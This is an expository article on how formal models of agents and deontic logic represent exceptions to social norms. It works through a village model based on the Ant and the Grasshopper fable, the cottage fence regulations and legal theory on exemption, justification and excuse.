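# Encoding Exceptions to Social Norms in Formal Models of Agents

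## Norms, exceptions and formal models of agents

A social norm is a breakable rule about what the members of a society must, must not or may do. Most norms have exceptions, which are circumstances where a norm that would otherwise apply does not bind. Ambulances may enter closed roads, and in most societies people who are too young or too ill to work may live on the work of others. People handle such cases with little effort and seldom write them all down, but anyone who builds a formal model of a society, or programs software agents to live by its rules, has to encode them. Normative multi-agent systems is the branch of computer science that studies how to do this, for groups of human or artificial agents guided by norms.

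According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), an agent that handles norms has to identify which ones apply, notice when someone follows or breaks them, and decide whether to follow them given the consequences. In older systems, designers translated each norm by hand from ordinary language into logic. Agents built on large language models mostly get their norms from written prompts and from training, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025). Hand-written rules still have the advantage that designers can prove what follows from them and, if an exception is wrong, trace the bad conclusion to a particular rule.

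### A village with two norms

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, use Aesop's fable of the Ant and the Grasshopper as a test case, modelling it as a small farming society. In summer each villager either plays or works to grow food for the winter. Work takes the whole season, and in the version in Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, a villager cannot do only part of it. A worker harvests two units of food and a player harvests nothing. Each villager needs one unit to survive the winter, and uneaten food spoils before the next summer. A worker therefore has one unit to spare, for feasting or for a neighbour who asks.

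Two villagers can each work or play during the summer, which gives four cases. If both work, both live and feast. If both play, both die. In the other two cases, only one works, and the other's life depends on whether the worker gives or refuses. The ant refuses, but the father gives in the parable of the Prodigal Son, which fits the same model.

To find norms for this society, Bench-Capon and Modgil borrow a device from the philosopher John Rawls and ask what villagers would choose if none of them knew which part they were going to play. The worst-off villager does best when everybody works. Hence two norms:

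- N1: everyone must work in summer.
- N2: everyone must refuse food to those who did not work.

N2 is there to hold up N1. In the simulations that Bench-Capon and Modgil cite, norms collapse when nobody punishes those who break them.

Now take a village of ten: seven healthy farmers, a child, a sick adult and a constable. The farmers harvest fourteen units, enough to feed all ten and leave four for a feast. Under N1 and N2 as they stand, three of the ten starve. The child cannot do the work, so the threat of hunger deters nothing. The sick adult worked last summer and may well work next summer, which suggests that the rule ought to look at a passing condition and not at a type of person. The constable could work, but would then have no time to watch for idlers, and N2 starves the official whom the village needs to enforce N1. ("Work" here means growing food and nothing else.)

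Exempting these three from N1 does not save them, because N2 applies to anyone who did not work, and an exempt child has not worked. If the modeller narrows N2 to those who broke N1, the farmers may feed the child, but they may also eat the spare unit themselves. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore pair exceptions to N1 with a further norm that obliges people to feed the exempt.

### The basic concepts

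Deontic logic, the logic of norms, supplies most of the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A norm that agents must do something | Villagers must work in summer |
| Prohibition | A norm that agents must not do something | Villagers must not feed idlers |
| Weak permission | The absence of a prohibition | Singing at harvest, on which the village has no rule |
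| Strong permission | An explicit norm that allows the act | "The sick may rest in summer" |
| Exemption | An exception to an obligation | The sick adult's release from N1 |
| Violation | Conduct contrary to a norm that does bind the agent in that situation | The grasshopper's summer of play |

The child and the grasshopper both spend the summer idle, but only the grasshopper violates N1. An observer could not tell from their behavior which of them had violated the norm.

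Obligation and prohibition are interdefinable. What one ought to do is what one must not leave undone, as the philosopher G. H. von Wright put it in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963). Bench-Capon and Modgil word the first norm as a duty to work in one paper and as a ban on play in the other. The two wordings are equivalent as long as work and play are the only options. If the constable can also patrol, a constable who does so obeys the ban on play but breaks the duty to work. A modeller can thus create or remove the need for an exception merely by choosing which actions to name.

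Von Wright also distinguishes the people a norm addresses from the condition under which it applies. "Children under 12 must not work the lift" addresses people of a certain description, while an order to shut the window if it rains carries a condition. An exemption can go in either place. If N1 addresses only adults, the child is exempt. If it applies to villagers only while they are in good health, the sick adult is exempt until the illness ends. The constable's case depends on an office, which exists only because other rules create it. Deontic logicians call those rules constitutive norms, because they define what counts as what, and call duties like N1 regulative norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn from reward, sets out both.

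Von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission because nobody can list all possible acts. New ones keep appearing, and a lawgiver who has never heard of tobacco has neither allowed nor banned it. The distinction matters for exemptions. If N1 simply addresses adults, the child's freedom to play is weak, and any later rule that everyone must help with the weeding will apply to the child. An explicit permission can withstand a later rule. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, retell a story by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin in which King Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and his minister, who has no power to alter the king's permissions, then bans it all week. The ban has no effect on Saturdays. They also quote Norberto Bobbio, for whom permissive norms serve to lift an imperative in certain circumstances or for certain persons, which is close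 to a definition of exemption.

Strong permissions vary in strength. In the weakest form, the authority only tolerates the act. Von Wright calls the permission a right if others must not hinder the act, and a claim if they must make it possible. The child needs a claim, because permission to stay out of the fields is of little use without food in winter.

Formal systems can fail to respect permissions that make exceptions to prohibitions. Hansen and van der Torre consider a code that forbids killing but permits it in self-defence. In one earlier logic, the prohibition still followed for a person acting in self-defence, because the procedure for resolving conflicts ignored permissions. Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* addresses a related problem, in which an explicit permission that conflicts with the obligations makes the whole code inconsistent. Stolpe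 ranks explicit permissions above obligations, which yields a formal concept of exemption. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) still treat how to define obligations with exceptions as a research question.

### Transition systems and rule-based frameworks

A transition system is a model made of states and of the actions that lead from one state to another. In the village model a state records whether each of two villagers is alive, how much food each has, and whether it is summer or winter. The grasshopper's fate depends on the ant as well, so each step is a joint action, meaning the combination of what all agents do at that step, with no common purpose implied. (The action-based alternating transition system, or AATS, is the formal version.)

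Designers use such models to find out which states a society can reach. In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Bench-Capon explains the method with two trains that run in opposite directions and share one tunnel. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, which gives nine states, one of which is a crash. The designer proposes a norm that the eastbound train gives way, deletes the steps that the norm forbids, and runs a model checker, a program that searches the diagram for any path that still leads to the crash. The models grow quickly because every yes-or-no fact in a state doubles the number of possible states. Recording whether each of two villagers is a child, is sick or is the constable multiplies the number of states by up to 64.

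A rule-based framework stores facts about the present situation and rules for what follows when certain conditions hold. A typical rule, from *Contemporary Agent Technology*, obliges an agent to pay a fee if it enters a park. In *Norm-Oriented Programming of Electronic Institutions*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2007) designed a rule language of this type to track agents' permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Such a framework can be used to work out which obligations each agent has at a given moment, including while the agents are acting.

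Rules also make exceptions shorter to state. Instead of listing what a train must do in each of the nine states, Bench-Capon gives a rule that trains must move, an exception that an eastbound train must idle when waiting, and an exception to that exception that it must move if the westbound train is away. Legislation often follows this pattern. The two types of model work well together because the rules determine what a norm requires and the transition system shows what happens if agents comply or don't.

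### Regimentation

The easiest way to put a norm into a transition system is to delete the forbidden steps permanently, so that agents cannot break the norm. This is called regimentation. Regulation, by contrast, leaves the act possible and relies on agents to refrain. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with first drawing this contrast, and remark that a constraint nobody can violate looks more like the conservation of energy than like a norm. Bench-Capon illustrates the difference with an army that wants two machine gunners to hold their post. Chaining them to their guns is regimentation, while shooting deserters or training the men in loyalty to each other leaves desertion possible.

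Regimentation is useful in some settings. Software can grey out a forbidden menu item, and a bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account, though it cannot stop a customer from writing a bad cheque. Deleting forbidden steps from a model is also a convenient way to test what a norm would achieve if everyone complied. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as an architectural decision for AI agents that manage buildings.

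Regimentation is a poor fit for exemptions. To regiment N1, the modeller deletes every summer action except work. The child, who cannot work, is left with no action, and since each step needs an action from every agent, the model halts in its first summer. Regimenting N2 removes the act of giving, so no farmer can feed the child either. The modeller could restore play for the child alone, but a step that remains because the village granted an exemption looks the same as a step the village never made a rule about. The model therefore cannot distinguish weak from strong permission, which is why Bench-Capon and Modgil find permissions "rather mysterious" in models of this type. The exemption also cannot be compared with a violation, because the grasshopper can only work.

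Designers also fail to foresee some situations. If the westbound train breaks down in the tunnel, the only way to rescue its passengers may be for the eastbound train to enter slowly too. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that what agents should and should not do can be fully described only in small, controlled environments. They also warn that regimentation is tempting in digital settings because it is easy, and that it can infringe people's rights and hide the disobedience that shows a rule is bad. An exemption makes most sense as part of a norm that agents can break.

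### Why exceptions resist listing

Exceptions written into a rule may not cover every case that should be excused. For example, a rule that everyone must work in summer unless they are a child, sick or the constable does not excuse a farmer who gives birth in July, burns both hands or has to sit with a dying parent.

The standard example in logic is "All birds fly," which is false because ostriches and penguins do not. Adding "unless it is an ostrich or a penguin" still leaves out dead birds and birds with a wing in a cast, and nobody can say when the list is complete. This difficulty is called the qualification problem, and John McCarthy opened *Circumscription*, his memo on a logic for such cases, with it. A long list also makes the rule hard to use. To conclude by strict deduction that Tweety the bird flies, one must first establish that Tweety is not an ostrich, a penguin, dead, or any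 other exception on the list. Likewise, to conclude that a given farmer must work, the village would have to rule out every ground of exemption, including those that nobody has yet raised.

Classical logic cannot solve this problem because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. In everyday reasoning, people infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then retract the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes reasoning that allows such retractions as defeasible. McCarthy's version lets a reasoner assume that the only objects with a certain property are those it can show to have it. In the village example, the reasoner concludes that a farmer must work unless the known facts show an exemption, and it can withdraw that conclusion on learning that the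 farmer is ill, without changing N1. Several later systems build on the same idea, including defeasible logic, which has explicit rules and priorities.

Exceptions to norms differ from exceptions to generalizations about birds in two ways. First, people decide who is exempt from a norm. A village decides whether its constable is exempt, but penguins can't fly whatever anyone thinks. Second, wrongly applying a norm can do more harm than wrongly assuming that Tweety can fly. If a farmer's illness is discovered only after the winter, the farmer has already gone without food.

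The order in which people issue norms can also matter. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) proves that, under its own rules of inference, a later permission or obligation adds an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers the same conduct, and a later, broader prohibition defeats an earlier permission within its scope. If a village council permits the sick to rest, and a year later announces again that nobody may be idle in summer, the repeated prohibition cancels the exemption under these rules, though the council may not have intended this.

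### The order of the work

The modeller should classify the case before choosing a formalism, since an idle villager may be exempt, may be violating N1, or may fall outside what the rule was ever about. The modeller then decides who is exempt, which depends more on the village's values and its stock of food than on logic. The next step is to choose a representation, whether a transition system, a set of arguments or rules with priorities. This choice is hard enough that *Know your exceptions*, a 2024 paper that also starts from flightless birds, compares four formalisms simply to show what each assumes. The exemption must also work for agents who act on partial knowledge, such as a farmer who must decide in January whether the person at the door was really ill in July. The modeller then tests the result against people's judgments and in simulated populations, where some agents may learn to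 feign illness, and amends the norm when a case turns up that no exception covers.

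## Telling an exception from a violation and from the limits of a rule

A villager who is idle in August may be exempt from N1, may be violating it, or may be outside its scope. Confusing these cases can produce an encoding that omits violations or includes duties that nobody has.

### The cottage regulations

The usual example in deontic logic is a set of rules for holiday cottages, which Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, devised and which they restate in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*:

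- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Suppose a rule bans fences at cottages, except by the sea, and a second rule says that any fence that breaks the ban must be white. The seaside rule is an exception, so the ban does not apply to a fenced cottage by the sea and its owner owes no fine. The white-fence rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that comes into force when someone breaks another obligation. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence obeys this rule but still breaks the ban, and has to pay any fine for having a fence.

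The two rules are similar in form. Each has a condition, covers fewer situations than the ban, and conflicts with it, since a white fence is still a fence. Many rule systems resolve conflicts by priority, usually in favour of the more specific rule. A modeller who applies that policy to every specific rule gets the results in the right-hand column.

| Cottage | Intended result | Result if every specific rule is an exception |
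|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | No violation | No violation |
| Inland, white fence | Breaks the ban | No violation |
| Inland, black fence | Breaks the ban and the white-fence rule | Breaks only the white-fence rule |
| By the sea, white fence | No violation | No violation |

Under this policy nobody can break the ban on fences, because the white-fence rule displaces it as soon as there is a fence. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls this the drowning effect. The same thing would happen in the village if it added a rule that anyone who plays in summer must play quietly, since a grasshopper who sang quietly all summer would then violate nothing.

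Standard deontic logic, the earliest system, has a different problem with the white-fence rule. It implies that anyone who must do something must also do whatever that entails. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence yields a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. The best-known case of this problem is the "gentle murderer", who must not kill but, if he does, must kill gently. Prakken and Sergot trace the failure to the logic recognizing only two grades of situation, ideal and non-ideal. They instead use systems that rank situations. In these, O(B/A), read "given A, it ought to be that B", is true when B holds in the best of the situations where A holds. For an inland cottage, having no fence ranks highest, then a white fence, then a black one. Given that there is a fence, it ought to be white, although having no fence would still have been better.

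In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) encode the regulations in answer set programming, a rule language in which a solver searches for the sets of conclusions that best satisfy the rules. They point out that treating the white-fence rule as an exception would turn it into "There may be a fence if it is white", which is a different regulation. They first sort each norm into one of six kinds, with separate templates for obligations with exceptions and for contrary-to-duty obligations. The wording leaves unclear whether a fence by the sea must be white. They read it as not requiring this, because the white-fence rule exists to limit the damage from breaking the ban, and the ban does not apply by the sea. An exception to a norm should therefore usually switch off the contrary-to-duty rules attached to that norm. For example, a sick villager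 who is free to rest in summer need not rest quietly.

### Overridden norms and broken norms

In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, van der Torre and Tan (1999) make the problem harder by changing the exception so that a cottage next to a cliff should have a white fence. The rule that any fence should be white stays in place. An inspector who finds a white fence can't tell from the fence alone whether it is an offence, because the regulations require it if the cottage is next to a cliff and forbid it elsewhere.

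Van der Torre and Tan call the two outcomes "cancelled" and "overshadowed". Next to a cliff, the ban on fences is cancelled and has no force. Away from the cliff, the white-fence rule only overshadows the ban. An owner who has put up a fence there must make it white, but the ban is still in force and the owner has broken it. Van der Torre and Tan presume that conduct contrary to a norm is a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the norm. Their reason comes from law, where offenders should have as little opportunity as possible to pass off their conduct as exceptional.

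To distinguish these cases formally, van der Torre and Tan rank situations twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal they are. They also separate what the agent decides from what is already given, which they call parameters. The fence and its colour are decisions, while the cliff is a parameter. Roughly, an agent has violated a duty if, with the parameters held fixed, the agent's conduct has ruled out a better and no less normal outcome. Removing the fence from the inland cottage would make things better, so the fence is a violation. Removing it at the cliff would make things worse, so the fence is not a violation there.

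This comparison works well for the village if the modeller holds a villager's age and health fixed and changes only play to work. The change is an improvement for the grasshopper, but not for the sick adult as long as the village ranks a sick person's rest at least as high as their labour. A modeller who also changed health would compare the sick adult to a healthy worker and wrongly find a violation.

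The logic takes a lot of computation to run. Whether it accepts a set of norms depends on the order in which they arrive, and its main notion of inference considers every order, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten norms. A modeller can still use the comparison by hand.

### Three conditions for an exception

Parent supplies a definition that is easier to check. Write each rule as "if b, then h", where b is its condition and h is what it requires. A specific rule overrides a general one when all of these hold:

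- **Conflict.** Given the fixed facts of the domain, nobody can satisfy both requirements.
- **Specificity.** The condition of the specific rule entails that of the general rule, but the reverse does not hold.
- **Compatibility.** The condition of the specific rule is logically consistent with obeying the general rule.

The compatibility condition, which Parent takes from earlier work by Tan and van der Torre, separates the two cottage rules. A cottage can be by the sea and have no fence, so the seaside rule meets the condition. The white-fence rule fails it because a cottage cannot both have a fence and have no fence. In the village example, being sick is compatible with working, so a rule for the sick can be an exception to N1. A rule about how to play cannot be an exception, because playing is incompatible with working.

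Parent states the definition only for obligations. The seaside rule, like most exemptions, is a permission, so the modeller has to extend the definition by treating what the permission allows as if it were required. A modeller may well store the child's inability to do farm work as a fixed fact. If the compatibility check included that fact, being a child would be inconsistent with obeying N1, and the child's exemption would wrongly look like a contrary-to-duty rule. Parent's definition avoids this by using fixed facts only in the conflict check.

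The 2026 semantics also fixes a fault in systems that rank situations only by how good they are. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, one ought not to eat with one's fingers, but one ought to if served asparagus. In the best situations nobody eats with their fingers, and in the best asparagus situations everybody does, so none of the best situations includes asparagus. Such a system therefore implies that one ought not to be served asparagus. By the same reasoning, if everyone must work and the sick must rest, then falling sick is a breach of duty. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

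Like van der Torre and Tan, Parent uses two rankings, but builds each by a different method. In the ranking by goodness, a diner who eats asparagus by hand ranks as high as one who has no asparagus and uses a fork, so the exception does not count as worse. The ranking by normality preserves the general rule, because the logic evaluates "one ought not to eat with one's fingers" only in the most normal situations, and those contain no asparagus. To get this result, the modeller must add a statement that the exceptional condition is not normal, for instance that villagers are normally not sick. That assumption is fair with one sick adult in a village of ten, but would be harder to defend during an epidemic.

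### Is an exception only a narrower rule?

So far the exceptions have been separate rules. The village could instead build them into N1 by writing "every healthy adult except the constable must work". In "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that the choice is only about wording. He finds "no logical distinction" between exceptions and what they are exceptions to, in a passage quoted in Finkelstein's *When the Rule Swallows the Exception* (2000). Exceptions appear when the available words cover more than the lawgiver wants to regulate. English has the word "fornication", so a ban on it needs no exception for married couples. Without the word, a lawgiver would have to ban sexual relations and make an exception for spouses, and the same people would be guilty.

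Schauer is right in classical logic, where "everyone must work unless sick" and "everyone who is not sick must work" are equivalent. In a transition system whose states record everyone's health, the same steps violate both versions.

The reply, which Luis Duarte d'Almeida developed in *A Proof-Based Account of Legal Exceptions* (2013) and later in *Allowing for Exceptions* (2015), concerns what happens when the facts are uncertain. On his account, whoever enforces a rule has to show that it applies, and whoever wants to escape it has to show that an exception applies. Suppose a villager spent the summer indoors, and in January nobody can establish why.

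| What the village can establish | "Every healthy villager must work" | "Everyone must work unless sick" |
|---|---|---|
| The villager was healthy | Violation | Violation |
| The villager was sick | No violation | No violation |
| Neither | No violation | Violation |

Schauer calls the argument convincing in *Allowing for Exceptions*, his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The argument leaves his original claim intact when everybody knows all the facts. Villagers, judges and software agents seldom do, and for them the wordings lead to different verdicts.

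Rule languages can directly express the difference between an exception to a rule and a limit on when the rule applies. In the template that Hatschka and colleagues give for obligations with exceptions, the exception is negated by a "not" that holds whenever there is no evidence for the exception. A villager whose illness is unproved must therefore still work. If the modeller instead makes health a condition of the duty, the program must establish that the villager was healthy before it derives any duty to work. In choosing between the two, the modeller decides who bears the burden of proof, perhaps unintentionally.

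The burden of proof can also be split. In American criminal law, as Finkelstein explains, the prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt, but a state may require the defendant to prove a separate defence. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute for the American states, the defendant only has to produce some evidence of a justification or excuse, and the prosecution then has to disprove it. A village could likewise ask sick villagers for a neighbour's word and then require the accuser to disprove the illness. Villagers who offered no evidence would probably lose, but they would not be breaking a further norm.

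Finkelstein also objects to Schauer that some exceptions are not corrections to a rule, and this objection does not depend on proof. She agrees that when applying a rule would defeat the rule's own purpose, making room for that case amounts to correcting the rule. But when a rule serves its purpose well and conflicts with a different rule or principle, she considers the exception a true one, because the rule needs no correction and people can still regard themselves as bound by it. She acknowledges that this requires a system with more than one purpose, at least in practice. The village is a borderline case. It chose its norms only for the sake of the worst-off villager, so on her test its exemptions may all be corrections to N1, unless it also cares about something else, such as sparing the sick from pain.

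Wording also affects what people infer about cases that a rule does not mention. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, traces the proverb to Cicero's defence of Balbus, a man from Gades whose enemies had challenged his Roman citizenship. Rome's treaties with some other peoples barred them from citizenship, but its treaty with Gades did not. Cicero argued that the bars were exceptions, which implied a general permission in all other cases. Similarly, "everyone must work except children and the sick" suggests that the village considered who should be exempt and meant to include everyone else. "Adults must work" does not suggest that the village Considered, for example, a travelling musician who stays for the summer.

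Some people are outside a rule's scope. Schauer's review contrasts a runner, to whom a speed limit for vehicles never applied, with a driver who speeds to get a wounded person to hospital. The limit applies to the driver, but something more important overrides it. A modeller can leave the runner out of the speed rule, but needs to record the reason for overriding it in the driver's case.

### Exemption, justification and excuse

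The driver has a justification, meaning that speeding was the right thing to do in the circumstances. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong and denies only that the agent deserves blame, or full blame, for it. With an exemption there is nothing to defend, because the agent had no duty to perform the act in the first place. (Some writers on criminal law use "exemption" more narrowly, for people such as small children whom nobody can hold responsible.)

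A healthy farmer stays at home all summer because the constable wrongly told him that he was on the sick list. He has violated N1, because it applied to him and he did not work, but most people would excuse him. If N1 forbade only deliberate idleness, his mistake would also affect whether he had violated it. Theft works this way, as Finkelstein notes, because it requires an intention to deprive someone else of property. A person who takes a coat believing it to be her own has therefore not committed theft and needs no exception.

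The difference affects whom the farmers may feed in winter. If N2 denies food only to those who broke N1, the farmers may feed an exempt villager but must refuse the misinformed farmer, who did break it. To feed him, the village needs an exception to N2. In general, an excuse belongs in the norm that sets the penalty and an exemption in the norm that sets the duty. If a modeller encodes the excuse as an exemption from N1, the farmer will be fed, but the model will lose the record that the village was one worker short because of the constable's error.

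### Five villagers

These distinctions can be put to work as four questions, in this order:

1. Do the terms of the norm cover this agent and this act? If they don't, the case lies outside the norm.
2. Does a rule that meets Parent's three conditions apply? If so, the case is an exception.
3. Does some other norm or value outweigh this one, even though no such rule applies? If so, the act has a justification.
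4. If the answer to both of the last two questions is no, the act is a violation. Is there an excuse that should lift the penalty?

N1 applies to everyone, including the child, so the child's freedom from work is an exception. If the village had written "every adult must work", the norm would not apply to the child at all. The burden of proof matters little in choosing between the two wordings, since nobody in a village of ten disputes who is a child. The norm about food is a reason to prefer the wider wording, because it obliges people to feed the exempt. Under the narrower wording the child is not exempt from anything, so the village would have to mention children separately in the food norm.

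**The sick adult** is also an exception. Neighbours can easily see that someone is missing from the fields, but not why, so it makes sense for the sick person to provide the evidence. This classification assumes that illness is a parameter. If a villager made himself ill to get out of the harvest, his health was partly his own decision, and we should compare his summer with the one he would have had if he hadn't made himself ill. By that comparison, he violated N1.

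The idle grasshopper is a healthy adult who holds no office, and no other norm or value outweighs N1 in his case, so he violated it. Obeying a rule about quiet play would not change that. Given van der Torre and Tan's presumption, neither would claiming that his case is somehow special.

**The constable.** A constable can hold the office and still work in the fields, but cannot do that work while patrolling all summer, so a duty to patrol meets Parent's conditions and creates an exception to N1. It should be a duty rather than just a permission to leave the fields. Under Parent's definition of a violation, a constable who sleeps through the summer violates the duty to patrol but not N1, because the special duty applies. If the village had only permitted the constable to leave the fields, sleeping would have broken no norm at all. If N1 is worded as a ban on play, it does not cover patrolling,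 so the constable needs no exception.

In spring a farmer promised a neighbour her spare unit of food for a wedding feast. She worked all summer, but the harvest failed and she brought in only one unit instead of two. She ate it to stay alive. She obeyed N1 but broke the norm that people must keep their promises, whose terms cover her. She was justified because her survival outweighs the feast. Her case is not an exception like the seaside fence, because the village has no special rule about promises in bad years.

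Van der Torre and Tan use almost this case to mark the boundary of their theory. The ban on fences does not apply at all at the cliff, but a promise that someone breaks to prevent a disaster remains a prima facie obligation, a duty that holds unless something outweighs it. Such a duty can come back into effect, so if another farmer gives her a unit in January, before the wedding, she has to hand it over. But if the village had a rule that promises of food lapse when the harvest fails, the promise would be void and the neighbour could not ask for anything.

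## Deciding who is exempt

Calling the sick adult exempt from N1 assumes that the village has already decided who counts as sick. A program that applies N1 needs a yes or no for every villager, and "The young, the sick and officials need not work" is too vague to settle the case of a girl who turns twelve in July, a man with a bad back or the woman who keeps the keys to the grain store. It also doesn't specify how long a condition must last. Farm work in the model takes the whole summer, so two weeks of fever at harvest time must either exempt a farmer for the entire season or not count at all.

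To turn the phrase into a specification, the modeller must choose the groups, define their boundaries and name who decides doubtful cases. The size of the harvest limits how generous these choices can be.

### Candidates for exemption

Bench-Capon and Modgil list groups that various societies have excused from growing food. The right-hand column adds questions the village would have to answer before a program could apply each exemption.

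| Group | Reason for the exemption | Questions for the village |
|---|---|---|
| People unable to work | Age or illness | How old, how ill and for how long? |
| Carers | Children need looking after | Up to what age? Does care for a sick adult count? |
| Bards | They entertain people and keep the community's history | Does the role go by birth or by talent? |
| Law enforcers | They spare everyone else the cost of punishing | How many does the village need? |
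| Other officials | They lead, or hand out alms | Which offices qualify? |
| Clergy | They serve the village's religion | Must everyone support them, or only believers? |
| Builders | They put up monuments and cathedrals | Does the exemption end with the building? |
| A leisured class | Inherited status | Should the village have one at all? |

Few villages could feed all these people, and which of them a village feeds depends on what it values. A devout village will support a priest, for example, and a compassionate one will count more people as unable to work.

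### Incapacity and useful roles

A child is exempt from farming because they can't do it, regardless of what the village decides. A bard is able to farm but is exempt because the village prefers to have the songs. The bard's exemption should last only as long as the role and, like the constable's, can carry duties.

The two also differ in how many people will want them. Hardly anyone wants to be ill, but Bench-Capon and Modgil expect many of the roles to be attractive because they bring prestige and a chance to master a skill, so the village will want to limit how many people hold them. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), which models an institution as a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms, includes a class of "cardinality norms" as well as obligations. A modeller could use these to specify that the village has one constable and at most two bards. A quota for the sick would make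 no sense, because villagers who fell ill after it was filled still couldn't farm.

Carers are harder to classify. Bench-Capon and Modgil group them with the people who cannot work, but most carers could farm if someone else watched the children. If the village treats care as a role, it can appoint one adult to watch all the children so that the other parents can farm.

One person may also qualify on both grounds. Bards have often been blind, including Turlough O'Carolan in eighteenth-century Ireland and, according to tradition, Homer. If the model records only that such a villager is exempt as a bard, he loses the exemption when he stops singing, although he is no better able to harvest. The model should store each ground separately and exempt anyone who has at least one.

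In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon proposed a duty to give alms to "those unable to support themselves". Taken literally, this includes the grasshopper, who cannot support himself once winter comes. Bench-Capon and Modgil later added the words "for good reason", and they count both incapacity and worthwhile unpaid activity as good reasons. This excludes the grasshopper, but a program cannot apply the condition until someone lists the good reasons.

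Bench-Capon and Modgil also consider changing N1 itself, so that everyone must either farm or take part in approved play, which they define as activities that others will pay for. A bard with a paying audience then obeys N1 and needs no exemption. The test depends on the person as well as the activity, since people will pay to watch Lionel Messi play football but not to watch most of us. With this test, the village doesn't need to list worthy occupations, but useful work that nobody pays for, such as a parent's care for a child, is excluded. If the state decides what to approve, its choices may differ from the public's, and Bench-Capon and Modgil remark that opera often gets subsidies and football never does.

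### Boundaries in different societies

England once had a law very like N1 and N2. In June 1349, when the Black Death had killed many farm workers, the *Ordinance of Laborers* obliged every man and woman "able in body" and under sixty to serve whoever required them, at the old wages. It left out people who traded, practised a craft, farmed their own land, already served someone else or had enough to live on. It also forbade anyone to give alms to beggars who were able to work. The sick needed no exception, because the duty covered only the able-bodied. The idle rich were exempt, an exemption that Bench-Capon and Modgil think people choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would avoid.

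The English colony at Jamestown had a shorter list of exemptions. Captain John Smith writes in *The Generall Historie of Virginia, New-England, and the Summer Isles* (1624) that, after taking charge in 1608, he announced that "he that will not work shall not eat (except by sickness he be disabled)". He writes that he later added that the sick should share equally in what the others gathered. Together these orders amount to N1, N2, one exemption and the further norm that people must feed the exempt.

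Societies that agree the old and the young should not have to work still set the limits at different ages. According to Bench-Capon and Modgil, the minimum age for paid work has risen steadily. Many countries also restrict children's working hours, which the village model cannot represent. Retirement ages vary with a society's values and with what it can afford. Britain's treatment of idle adults has varied too. Bench-Capon and Modgil contrast the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which was much concerned with separating the deserving from the undeserving poor, with the Supplementary Benefits Act of 1976, which was based on the principle that every citizen had a right to a minimum of support. A village that adopted the 1976 principle would have to give up N2.

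### Open texture

Once the village has chosen its groups, the words for them can still be unclear in some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general language open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of its features, so whoever applies the rule has to choose whether to include them. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words. Likewise, a farmer with pneumonia is plainly sick, but it is unclear whether the word covers a farmer with hay fever or one who cannot sleep after a death in the family.

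Hart thought that lawmakers should not even aim for a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance. They do not know what circumstances will arise, so they have not yet decided what they want to happen in them. A village that has never seen an illness that comes and goes from week to week has no policy on whether people who have it should farm. Lawmakers can gain certainty by fixing the meaning of a word, but they then settle future cases, in Hart's phrase, "in advance, but also in the dark".

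A modeller can't avoid some freezing of meaning, because a condition such as *sick(x)* must come out true or false before a program can use it. Hart also warns against giving a word the same meaning in every rule, a mistake programmers are prone to because they like to reuse definitions. A cook with a stomach infection may be well enough to harvest but should not prepare the feast. It is safer to define *too ill to farm* for N1 and a separate condition for preparing food.

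Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller argued that even the plain cases depend on what a rule is for. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's example of a military truck in working order that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without asking what the ban was for. The same difficulty arises in the village when a farmer catches an infectious disease that hasn't weakened her yet. Anyone would call her sick. If the exemption exists because sick people can't farm, she should work, but if it exists to protect the other farmers, she should stay at home. Such cases are easier to settle if the modeller writes down the exemption's purpose next to the definition.

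### Thresholds, lists, certificates and standards

A fixed threshold, such as an age limit, is the easiest way to decide who is exempt. Anyone who knows a villager's date of birth can apply it, everyone gets the same answer, and families can plan years ahead. The village only has to record births and set a date for calculating ages, such as the first day of summer. But age is only loosely related to the ability to farm, so the rule will exempt some strong sixty-year-olds but not some frail forty-year-olds.

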